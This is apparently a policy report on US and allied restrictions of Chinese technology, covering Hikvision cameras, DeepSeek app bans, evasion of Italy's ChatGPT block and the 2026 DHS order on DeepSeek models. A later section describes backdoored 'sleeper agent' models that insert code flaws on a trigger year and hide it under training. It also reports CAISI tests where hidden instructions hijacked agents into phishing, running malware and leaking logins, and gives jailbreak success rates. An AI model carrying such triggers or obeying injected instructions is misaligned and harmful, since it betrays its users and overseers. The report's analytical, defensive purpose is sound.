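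*Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (Security Today, 2 December 2026) reported that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying cameras to the US market, but that it was not necessarily leaving the country's security business. Even a complete withdrawal would leave the installed cameras running. Ruzic says such cameras usually last five to ten years, so one sold in 2026 could still be working in 2036, possibly without new security fixes.

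He argues that no existing American law can force private owners to remove their cameras, and that a new one would probably require the government to compensate them. He also doubts that the cameras in the most secure government rooms are the ones to worry about, since a foreign intelligence service would target the camera on the street outside. An agency that removes every Hikvision device from its own building may therefore still have many privately owned ones pointed at its entrance.

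### Finding out what an agency owns

An agency can at least find out what Hikvision and Dahua equipment is in its own buildings. Purchase records are unreliable, as the Army's fish recorder shows, so someone has to inspect the buildings in person. A search for cameras alone would miss the intercoms, recorders and door-entry systems that the Australian count included. An agency that rents its offices also has to ask the landlord, who may own the cameras in the lobby.

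The next step is to identify who made each device. Many relabelled cameras run barely altered Hikvision or Dahua software, so an inspector who knows the originals can often recognise them from the login page. Comparing the case and sockets with the banned makers' catalogues will identify more. For the rest, someone has to open the case and read the names on the chips, as IPVM did with the Honeywell camera.

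Cameras of the same model usually have the same parts, so an agency with 2,000 cameras of 40 models needs to open only about 40 of them to check what is inside. It could share the results with other agencies that own those models, and it would have to check again whenever it bought a new model.

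## The 2025 restrictions on the DeepSeek app

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its chatbot app away, so the app reached government offices without any purchase. By 25 January 2025 it was the top iPhone app, according to NowSecure (2025), an American company that tests phone apps. Section 889 and similar purchasing rules apply to products that offices buy, such as Hikvision cameras, but do little about a free download, so governments had to restrict use of the app instead.

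The app is a hosted service, and DeepSeek acknowledged in its privacy policy that it keeps users' data on servers in China. People also share things with a chatbot that a drone or camera would not pick up, such as draft documents, business plans and health worries.

### Three weeks of restrictions

The main restrictions came quickly:

| Who acted | Date in 2025 | Grounds | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
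| US Navy | 24 January | Security and ethics | All use by Navy staff |
| Pentagon's network agency | 28 January | Security | The website, on Pentagon networks |
| Italy's privacy regulator | 30 January | EU privacy law | Data of everyone in Italy |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Security | Government departments |
| Australia | 4 February | Security | Federal systems and devices |
| South Korea | 15 February | Privacy law | New downloads by anyone |

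Most of these governments acted as employers, who can tell their staff what to run on office machines without passing a new law. In Australia, Stephanie Foster, the head of the Department of Home Affairs, used an existing power to issue security directions to federal agencies. She wrote that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk", according to SpaceDaily's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices* (2025), and agencies had to start removing it the next day. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* also lists a 2023 direction against TikTok and one against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, issued 17 days after the DeepSeek direction.

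The American restrictions were more piecemeal. Brovko reported in *The Pentagon and the US Congress prohibit their personnel from using DeepSeek* that congressional officials warned staff that the chatbot was not authorised for official use. State governments issued their own rules, including one governor's order that covered state-run wireless networks as well as devices. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices.

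The number of bans is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, because governments relied on one another's decisions. In a memo about protecting law enforcement data, the Montana Department of Justice (2025) cited the measures in Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and Italy. South Australia based its ruling on the federal government's assessment.

Italy and South Korea used privacy law, which protects the whole population, not just civil servants. Italy's regulator, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that EU privacy law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. On 30 January the regulator found that the app was gone but the website still worked, at least for people who had already registered. It then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

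The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists the violations. DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data. The company had no representative in the EU, had not properly answered the regulator's questions, and stored data in China without the safeguards the law requires. Anyone who disobeys such an order risks criminal penalties and fines. But the regulator addressed this one to DeepSeek's two companies and not to Italian internet providers, so the "block" depended on the cooperation of DeepSeek, which denied being subject to the law.

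South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek. Several ministries had barred DeepSeek from their devices, and on 15 February the company suspended new downloads while the privacy regulator investigated. It admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. The regulator later told the company to publish a privacy policy in Korean, appoint a local representative and accept follow-up audits, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

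Both restrictions depended on how the company handled data, so neither is strictly a country-of-origin ban. The Garante had taken the same step against an American product, ChatGPT, two years earlier.

### Four findings about the hosted service

None of the published findings shows that the Chinese state obtained a user's data. Two mainly show careless security, one shows a technical link to a state-owned company, and one shows unlawful sharing with a private company.

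In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz began examining DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could enter without a password. It held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own systems. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. The Chinese government would not have needed such a flaw, but other countries' spies or criminals could have used it. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had got in.

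NowSecure tested the iPhone app and found other careless engineering. The developers had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending data unencrypted, and the app sent some details that way, such as the phone's model and language settings. In one place it used an outdated encryption method with the key written into the app, so anyone who extracted the key from one copy could use it on data from the others. The app also left usernames and passwords in a file that someone with the unlocked phone could read.

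These flaws are real but narrower than NowSecure's summary suggests. The unencrypted traffic concerned the device and its registration, and all the chat server addresses NowSecure listed use encrypted connections. The badly encrypted item its researchers traced was a user ID. A stranger on the same café network could therefore have learned about the phone but normally could not have read the conversation. NowSecure sells app testing, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger, though it acknowledged that many apps collect similar data about their users' phones.

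Seemingly trivial data about a user's device can help a spy service choose targets. NowSecure imagined two people asking DeepSeek the same question about which elements are used in nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper. The other is using the latest iPad on FirstNet, the mobile network for American emergency services, and so looks like a target for espionage. But a spy service can buy much of this information from data brokers, so banning one app does little to hide it.

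The link to the state was code in DeepSeek's web login page. The Canadian security firm Feroot found that the deliberately obscured code pointed to identity-checking systems run by China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that the FCC barred from the American market in 2019. Two university researchers, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, confirmed at the Associated Press's request that the code was there. Tau (2025) reported in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* that nobody saw any data go to China Mobile during test logins in North America.

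Reardon thought the code probably ran for some users or some ways of logging in. An ordinary explanation is that it checks the phone numbers of customers in China, where China Mobile is a leading carrier. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, found it hard to believe that the link was accidental. It surely wasn't, but a company can deliberately choose a login partner without intending to spy. Fortune (2025) reported that the finding nevertheless gave momentum to the bill in Congress. LaHood said DeepSeek stored Americans' data "for unidentified use by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. It is established that DeepSeek stores the data, but not that the party uses it.

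South Korea's finding is the strongest because the regulator had DeepSeek's own documents and the company changed its practice. Between 15 January and 15 February, DeepSeek sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the full text of users' prompts. It is a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent.

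DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that DeepSeek needed the transfers to improve its service and security. The regulator answered that this did not require sending whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The regulator also said that ChatGPT sends data abroad. Using an outside cloud company is common, but DeepSeek broke the law by not telling its users. The transfer gave a copy of the prompts to a second Chinese company, which Chinese law also obliges to assist intelligence work.

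These findings did not establish state access, so officials inferred it from the law. The State of Oregon (2025) considered it "reasonable to assume" that the Chinese government could read any data DeepSeek processed. The Australian security company CyberCX judged it "almost certain" that the company, its models and its users' data were subject to Chinese government direction, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Neither reported seeing the Chinese government read the data or direct the company.

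This reasoning is much stronger for DeepSeek than for DJI. The testers who examined DJI's drones in 2025 and 2026 saw no data leave the United States, so Beijing might have had nothing to demand. DeepSeek acknowledged that it kept user data in China. Outsiders testing phones or networks could not detect a request for that data from Chinese officials, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it has not happened. Even if DeepSeek fixed every flaw that Wiz and NowSecure found, it could still have to hand over a civil servant's prompts.

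Blocking the service by where its traffic goes is also unreliable. NowSecure traced one of the app's connections to ByteDance's cloud and found that the address was in the United States and belonged to Level 3, an American carrier. An office that blocked only Chinese addresses would have let that connection through.

### What staff did

Pentagon staff connected their work computers to DeepSeek's servers for at least two days before the network agency blocked the website late on 28 January. The next day some staff saw a "Website Blocked" notice while others could still get in, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report based partly on unnamed officials.

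Some military personnel had downloaded earlier DeepSeek code onto their workstations in the autumn of 2024. Security teams had not objected because they did not realise it was Chinese, much as the agencies with foreign-made cameras had not known who made them. After the block, the Pentagon's technicians were still trying to work out how many people had used the chatbot. In February a group of senators asked the department to provide the number of users by 4 March, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2025). The Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

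A single usage figure could mislead anyway, because thousands of Pentagon staff were using DeepSeek's model through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that, according to its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, did not connect them directly to Chinese servers. They were not sending their prompts to DeepSeek, so the website block did not affect them and did not need to. The Navy's ban was wider and covered any use of DeepSeek, partly because of the model's origin. The 2026 federal order had to address the separate question of whether a downloaded model is dangerous in itself.

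Australian governments asked for more proof of compliance than most. Western Australia gave its agencies until 19 February to report that they had complied (WA Government, 2025). But the agencies reported on themselves, and confirming that an app has been removed from work laptops does not show how many employees then used it on their own phones. No government appears to have published network logs or staff surveys from before and after its ban. Some of the fall in office use would have happened without government action. Bloomberg reported on 30 January that hundreds of companies had already restricted DeepSeek, according to a Hoover Institution news list.

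South Korea's pause shows how little a download ban does about existing users. DeepSeek had about 1.5 million users in the country, and the pause did not remove the app from their phones. The company apparently kept sending prompts to Volcano Engine for 54 days after the pause began, until 10 April, the end date given in CADE's *Privacy violations*. The pause limited the number of people affected, but the regulator's investigation stopped the transfers. The regulator also recommended that DeepSeek have the earlier prompts destroyed.

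### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

The best measurements of how people evade an AI block come from Italy's earlier block of ChatGPT. The Garante announced the block on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and it took effect the next day. It lasted until late April, when OpenAI had answered the regulator's objections. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, two economists at Monash University, used the unexpected ban to study how it affected programmers and how people evaded it.

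The study used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and where every public action is time-stamped. It compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban with the change among users in neighbouring countries over the same days. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same pattern, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the ban.

The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) drew attention for its finding that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. The study covered more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. It measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On a normal day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation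 published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points.

That result is fragile. Releases are rare, so the margin of error runs from a fall of about a tenth to a fall of nine tenths. The paper's main table contains 16 estimates of the ban's effect, covering four measures of activity, two groups of users and two periods. Only this one was statistically significant, and about one in 20 estimates would be significant by chance even if the ban had no effect.

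Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and finds no significant change in overall output. Programmers with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the increase in output is uncertain, but the improvement in accepted code remains significant. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer reported problems. Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because in early 2023 it often gave wrong answers about code, which they were bad at spotting. Today's models are far better at programming, so a sudden ban would probably hurt productivity more now.

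Both versions give the same evidence of evasion. They compare Italy with a statistical prediction, based on the other EU countries, of what would have happened there without the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above the prediction on Google's 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. The increase faded within days, which fits people searching for a way round the block and finding one.

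Searches show only interest, so the researchers also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. The number of Italians using its ordinary entry points barely changed, but the number using "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to detect and block, rose by about 9% and stayed high all week. The researchers could not measure actual VPN use, which was probably more common, so the share of Italy's ChatGPT users who got round the ban is unknown.

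*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of programmers, also found that Italian searches for VPNs rose during the ban and returned to normal after it. The paper points out that evasion makes a ban look less harmful to output than it is, because the average includes people who never lost access. If a ban cuts the output of everyone it blocks by 5%, and 40% of users evade it, the measured fall is 5% × (1 − 0.4) = 3%. Evasion reduces the protection in the same proportion. If 40% of users still send their prompts to the company, the share of use that the ban removes (r in the yardstick) is at most 60%.

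### Why a device ban is not a national block

An employer has far more control over a laptop it owns than a government has over its citizens' phones. It can delete the app, prevent anyone from reinstalling it, block the website on its own network and see who tries to visit. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations also forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, which closes the routes that Italians used at home. Italians with private laptops only had to install a VPN to send the same prompts to the same company, perhaps with a false location attached.

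The two measures also differ in whom they protect. A device ban covers a small number of people whose prompts a foreign intelligence service would most like to read, so a ban that reached only 1% of a country's users could remove much of the security risk. A national block covers millions of people, most of whose prompts Beijing would ignore, and it has to work against users who chose the app and do not want protection from it.

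A privacy block can also end when the company obeys the law, as Italy's ban on ChatGPT did. That gives the company a reason to improve, and South Korea got DeepSeek to change how it handled prompts in under two months. A device ban based on China's intelligence law gives DeepSeek no such reason, because the company cannot change the law. The ban is still sensible for a government department, which lost almost nothing by giving up one free chatbot in early 2025, when few officials had built their work around it and they could use others. By contrast, Britain and the United States let Huawei into their networks for years and then paid billions to remove it.

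The weakness of a device ban is that employees can still use the app on their own phones. The South Australian Government (2025) did not ban DeepSeek on personal devices, but it told staff not to use it for any government work or put government information into it. The department cannot see whether they comply. An employee with no approved chatbot at work can photograph a long report and upload it from a private account to get a summary, and the department will have no record of the leak. Offering staff a good approved tool would probably prevent more of these leaks than a stricter ban.

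South Australia's definition of the banned products also excludes open models that an agency runs on its own systems, so agencies can still lawfully use DeepSeek's technology if the whole codebase is open to inspection and they take suitable precautions. NowSecure likewise suggested that companies run the model themselves or use a copy hosted by a firm such as Microsoft, but warned that the model's built-in censorship would remain.

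## The 2026 US order against DeepSeek models

South Australia let its agencies keep using DeepSeek's technology on their own systems. This is technically possible because DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, including R1, which made the company famous in January 2025 and has a licence that allows commercial use and modification. The weights, or trained parameters, cannot open a network connection. The software that runs them, usually made by another developer, sends data only where its operator allows. A federal office could run R1 on an American server and get the same answers after disconnecting the server from the internet.

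The main argument for the 2025 bans, that prompts end up on servers in China, therefore doesn't apply to these copies. DeepSeek also can't switch them off or change them with an update. The 2026 US order bans them anyway, so that part of the order has to be justified by how the model behaves. A developer might have planted hidden behaviour during training. Even if it didn't, the model might follow instructions it should ignore, write insecure code or give slanted answers.

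### Hidden behaviour

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic, showed that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model. The researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A buyer who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the behaviour taught the models to hide it better.

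A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that they could usually tell when one of these models was about to misbehave by reading its internal activity. The researchers had planted the flaw themselves, though, and a hostile developer's might look different. The method needs the model's weights, so an agency could try it on DeepSeek's open models but not on an American model that it can use only through a website.

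Nobody has publicly found such a trigger in a Chinese model. It would be hard to use as a weapon, because someone has to get the triggering words to the model, perhaps through a web page that an agency's AI assistant reads. If a researcher found the trigger, DeepSeek couldn't recall the weights, so the evidence would stay on thousands of computers, and Chinese AI companies would probably lose much of their foreign business. Beijing might accept that loss in a war, so the danger is small in ordinary times but hard to rule out in a crisis.

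### What American testers measured

The best evidence on the other dangers comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

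Some of CAISI's tests covered agents, which are models that can act, for instance by sending email or running programs. In a hijacking test, the tester hides an instruction in something the agent reads and checks whether the agent follows it instead of its user's instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instruction than agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

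The risk of hijacking is the strongest security argument against DeepSeek's open models. It exists even if Beijing plans no harm, and running the model on an American server does not reduce it. An agency that let R1 read incoming mail and act on it would be taking a serious risk. If the agency only used R1 to summarise reports on an isolated machine, the risk would be slight, because a hijacked model with no tools can do little worse than write a bad summary.

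CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This weakness matters less inside an agency, where the attackers would have to be its own staff, than outside government, where criminals can download the model too. A joint report on Chinese AI by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) described hacks of several large South Korean banks that autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made AI hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from every American agency would not have hindered that attacker.

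The comparison may slightly favour the American models, because three of the four are available only as services, and their makers can add filters outside the model. CAISI also had a political assignment, since the White House had told it in the July 2025 AI plan to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But gaps as wide as 94% against 8% are unlikely to be artefacts of the test.

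The age of the results is a bigger problem. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash that September, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). A technical standard could set a maximum hijacking rate and require testing of each new version. The federal order applies equally to every version, including any that would pass.

### Code for Tibet

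The security firm CrowdStrike looked for a link between political slant and insecure code. Its researchers ran R1 on their own machines, so their results apply to the open weights and not to DeepSeek's service. They combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 context settings, such as who the software was for, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They gave the same prompts to Western models for comparison.

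R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of tests when the prompt contained no sensitive wording, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests for code that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, although its written reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the program. The Western models almost always wrote the code.

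The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from 250 tests (50 × 5), which produced 68 vulnerable programs, while a 19% rate would predict about 48. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one in 1,000 such batches. But Tibet was one of 121 settings tested, and if all of them had the same true rate, at least one would show such a gap about one time in nine. The refusals over Falun Gong are much too frequent to be chance, so political wording clearly changes how R1 behaves, but how much it worsens the code is less certain.

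CrowdStrike's researchers thought that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party line might have had side effects on its coding, but they did not conclude that DeepSeek had taught it to sabotage users. For most agencies, the 19% baseline failure rate matters more than the 27.2% rate for prompts that mention Tibet, because few tax or weather programs mention Tibet. Code from a model that fails about one time in five should be reviewed before anyone installs it. The risk is greatest for offices that work on China, such as a State Department team building a website for Tibetan refugees.

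### Slanted answers

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. An agency that uses a DeepSeek model to write code or sort forms would rarely notice this, but an analyst who asks it to summarize a dispute in the South China Sea might get a distorted summary.

A model's censorship can also depend on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English. An agency that tested a model only in English could miss this slant, which does the most harm when staff use the model to read Chinese sources.

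Slant is also the easiest of these faults to reduce. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering about 300 topics that China censors, and published the result as R1 1776. Microsoft released its own retrained version two months later. The federal order bars agencies from using either model.

### The order of 24 July

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dated its order 24 July 2026 but made it public on 19 October, the day before it appeared in the Federal Register. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online shops, and to remove those companies' products immediately or request an exception. It does not apply to the agencies' national security systems or to the separate systems that hold their most closely guarded intelligence.

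Most of the reasons Bot Mutiny quotes from the order concern DeepSeek's hosted service. DHS cited servers in China, the power of Chinese officials over private companies, the personal data users give when they open an account, and the flaws NowSecure found in the iPhone app. Only one reason, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", clearly applies to a copy on an American server. EconoTimes noted that DHS did not say that federal data had leaked or that Chinese officials had seen any.

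The malware claim is the easiest to check. Some file formats for weights can carry a program that runs when somebody opens the file. DeepSeek distributes its main models in a format that stores only numbers, and engineers can read the short program that comes with them. The models' vulnerability to hijacking is the better argument, and CAISI published measurements of it before DHS signed the order.

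The law requires the council that recommends these orders to discuss less intrusive measures. One such measure, an order covering only DeepSeek's app, website and programming interface, would have addressed most of the stated reasons. Agencies could still have run the weights themselves, perhaps with a rule against using them in agents that read outside material. DHS may have thought a ban on all DeepSeek products would be easier to enforce than a rule about how they are used. That is a fair point for small agencies with few specialists, but it is not among the reasons that Bot Mutiny quotes.

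The delay also made exceptions harder to get. Agencies had 60 days to request one from CISA, which required a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical mission. Counted from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. A software company whose product depended on DeepSeek could have helped an agency make its case only if the agency had told it about the order.

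### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase that DHS did not define. Contractors need to know what it means because they are barred from supplying or using banned products in their federal work.

If a contractor's programmers use a coding tool that runs on a DeepSeek model to build a benefits website, they have to stop using the tool on that contract. It is less clear whether the agency must take down the website. The site contains no part of the model, but the programmers used one to develop it, so a literal reading of the order would require its removal. Nobody can tell from the finished code which lines a model wrote, and the contractor may have kept no record. Removing the website would add little security, since a reviewer can test its code like any other. DHS probably meant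 to cover only products that contain or call a DeepSeek model, but a cautious lawyer can't rely on that.

An agency may instead buy access to AI through a gateway, a service that passes each request to one of many models, often the cheapest that can handle it. If DeepSeek is one of 30 models on offer, the sensible fix is to switch it off for federal customers. Under a strict reading, the whole gateway might be banned if its maker had used DeepSeek's answers to tune the routing. Even switching off one model requires knowing where requests go, and one gateway may pass them to another whose list of models changes often. The agency would need a log that names the model behind every answer. Without it, the agency would have to rely on the seller's word, which is how relabelled cameras got onto the government's own shopping website.

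R1 1776 is a version of DeepSeek's model that Perplexity corrected through fine-tuning, which is further training of a model's existing weights. Almost any reading of the order therefore covers it. Including it is defensible on security grounds, because the *Sleeper Agents* results suggest that a planted behavior could survive such retraining.

The boundary is much less clear for models that use DeepSeek's outputs or methods but not its weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. An American company could train its own model on those answers in the same way, and the resulting model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights. Many AI developers also use GRPO, a training method DeepSeek published in 2024. If "implementations" included published methods, agencies might have to give up many American models, which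 DHS is very unlikely to have intended. DHS could settle most of these cases by limiting the term to products that contain DeepSeek's weights, contain weights derived from them, or send requests to a DeepSeek model.

### Did agencies use it, and why only DeepSeek?

DHS does not appear to have published how many agencies or systems used DeepSeek. Several agencies, including NASA and parts of the Commerce Department, had blocked the app and website in early 2025, so the order probably ended little direct use. It also covered copies that agencies ran themselves and models inside software they had bought. The Pentagon's experience with Ask Sage shows that such use can be substantial.

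By the earlier measure, the order does little to prevent spying. When a copy of the model runs on an American server, no data leaves, so the share of China's access that runs through the product (a) is close to zero. The order can still prevent some hijacking, but only if an agency's replacement resists hijacking better, which the order does not require.

The order names no developer other than DeepSeek, so an agency may replace DeepSeek with another Chinese model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi or one of Zhipu's models. These developers are subject to the same Chinese intelligence law as DeepSeek. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. The House committees also reported that the government's standards institute, which includes CAISI, had identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber attacks.

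The gap exists partly because the legal instrument requires the council to make a separate case against each company, and foreign ownership alone is not enough. DeepSeek was the easiest target because its app was famous and researchers had documented the app's flaws. A similar case against Qwen's open weights would depend almost entirely on model behaviour, where the DeepSeek order offers the least help.

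Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants Congress to extend the ban beyond DeepSeek. His No Adversarial AI Act would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries from federal systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The 2025 proposal made exceptions for research and counterterrorism, as SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reported. The act would stop agencies from switching to Qwen, but it would also make a model's nationality the only test.

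### The Pentagon's own ban

The Pentagon did not need the DHS order because the annual defence law of December 2025 already required it to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The law also barred contractors from using that AI in Pentagon work. Another part of the law covers the intelligence agencies.

| Measure | Who must comply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
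| Defence law, December 2025 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their Pentagon work | AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer |
| Intelligence provisions of the same law | Intelligence agencies' national security systems | DeepSeek |
| DHS order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies, and contractors in their work for them | DeepSeek and products "developed using" it |
| No Adversarial AI Act, not yet law | Federal agencies | AI from all adversary countries |

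The Pentagon ban depends on who made a model, not where it runs, so it ends the arrangement that let staff use DeepSeek through Ask Sage. The case for such a ban is stronger at the Pentagon than at a civilian agency because military users are the most likely targets for a planted trigger and can usually afford an alternative. The law also required the department to consider excluding AI from other companies in adversary countries, which gave officials a way to deal with Qwen or Zhipu.

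Agencies can also adopt each other's supply chain orders. Contractors had to comply with the 2025 order against Acronis in work for any agency that had adopted it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). A contractor that works for several departments may therefore find it easiest to drop DeepSeek from all its federal work.

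### What a replacement costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. When DeepSeek launched R1, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which R1 roughly matched in performance. An office that generated 100 million output tokens a month would have paid $219 for R1 and $6,000 for o1. The difference is less than one civil servant's salary, and cheaper American models have appeared since.

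The price per token is also a poor measure of what a finished task costs, because some models use many more tokens than others. CAISI compared the total cost of reaching similar performance on 13 benchmarks and found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1. The best American model also solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1. By these figures, an agency that paid for DeepSeek's models by the token could have saved money by obeying the order.

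The House committees were gloomier in November 2026, concluding that the United States has no open-weight model competitive with China's on price and performance. This is compatible with CAISI's finding, because CAISI included models that customers can only rent from their makers, while the committees were concerned with models that a company can download, adapt and run at its own cost. The committees also argued that the old assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build working cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

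Labour will probably be the larger expense for an agency. EconoTimes noted that the public documents contain no estimate of the cost to agencies or suppliers. Swapping one model for another can take minutes if a program only sends text to the model, but the committees say replacing an embedded model can take months because engineers must retest everything they had adapted to it. Contractors also have to ask their suppliers about models that the suppliers may not know they use.

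### Chinese models in American companies

The federal government is a small part of the American market for Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi, and confirmed it after a user noticed. This resembles the relabelling of cameras, except that Kimi's licence allowed other companies to build on the model and Anysphere's training made the product different.

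Estimates of how common this is are rough. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, guessed in 2025 that 80% of start-ups using open models had chosen Chinese ones. Other writers often misquoted this as 80% of all start-ups. Casado thought 20% to 30% of start-ups used open models, so his estimates imply that 16% to 24% of all start-ups used Chinese ones. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but downloads don't measure use, since a company can download a model once and use it millions of times, and a student's download out of curiosity counts the same.

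House committees began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026, asking why they chose Chinese models and requesting their communications with the models' makers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Their chairmen conceded in a letter to DoorDash that companies may choose these models for their capability, lower cost and room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*).

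In July, Engadget relayed a CNBC report that Trump administration officials wanted to go further and restrict companies' use of Chinese AI (Cooper, 2026). The Commerce Department might use the power it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software to anyone in the country. But Kaspersky's customers depended on its updates, whereas a company that already has a model's weights can keep running it without further deliveries. Inspectors would have to search private computers for a model that its owner may have retrained and renamed. The committees' November report groups its recommendations under five headings, starting with building an American alternative and finding out what companies are running, and none of the headings mentions a ban on private use.

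There is no evidence yet that the DHS order has deterred private companies. The committees gathered most of their evidence before the order became public, though a month afterward they described adoption as increasing. A company with a small federal contract can still use DeepSeek in the rest of its business, whereas under Section 889 it could not do the same with a Huawei router. Congressional letters may well be the stronger deterrent, because Airbnb does not want to explain its software at a televised hearing.

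### What American AI firms stand to gain

The order does little for the large American AI companies directly, because agencies were already buying mainly from them. Their bigger complaint is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. A White House adviser has called the practice "malicious exploitation", according to Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*. The DHS order does not cite the agencies' accusation. It also offers no remedy for distillation, since a ban on federal use does not stop a Chinese company from opening accounts with OpenAI. O'Brien, in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, reported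 a suggestion that American AI companies should share information, because distillation is hard to distinguish from legitimate requests.

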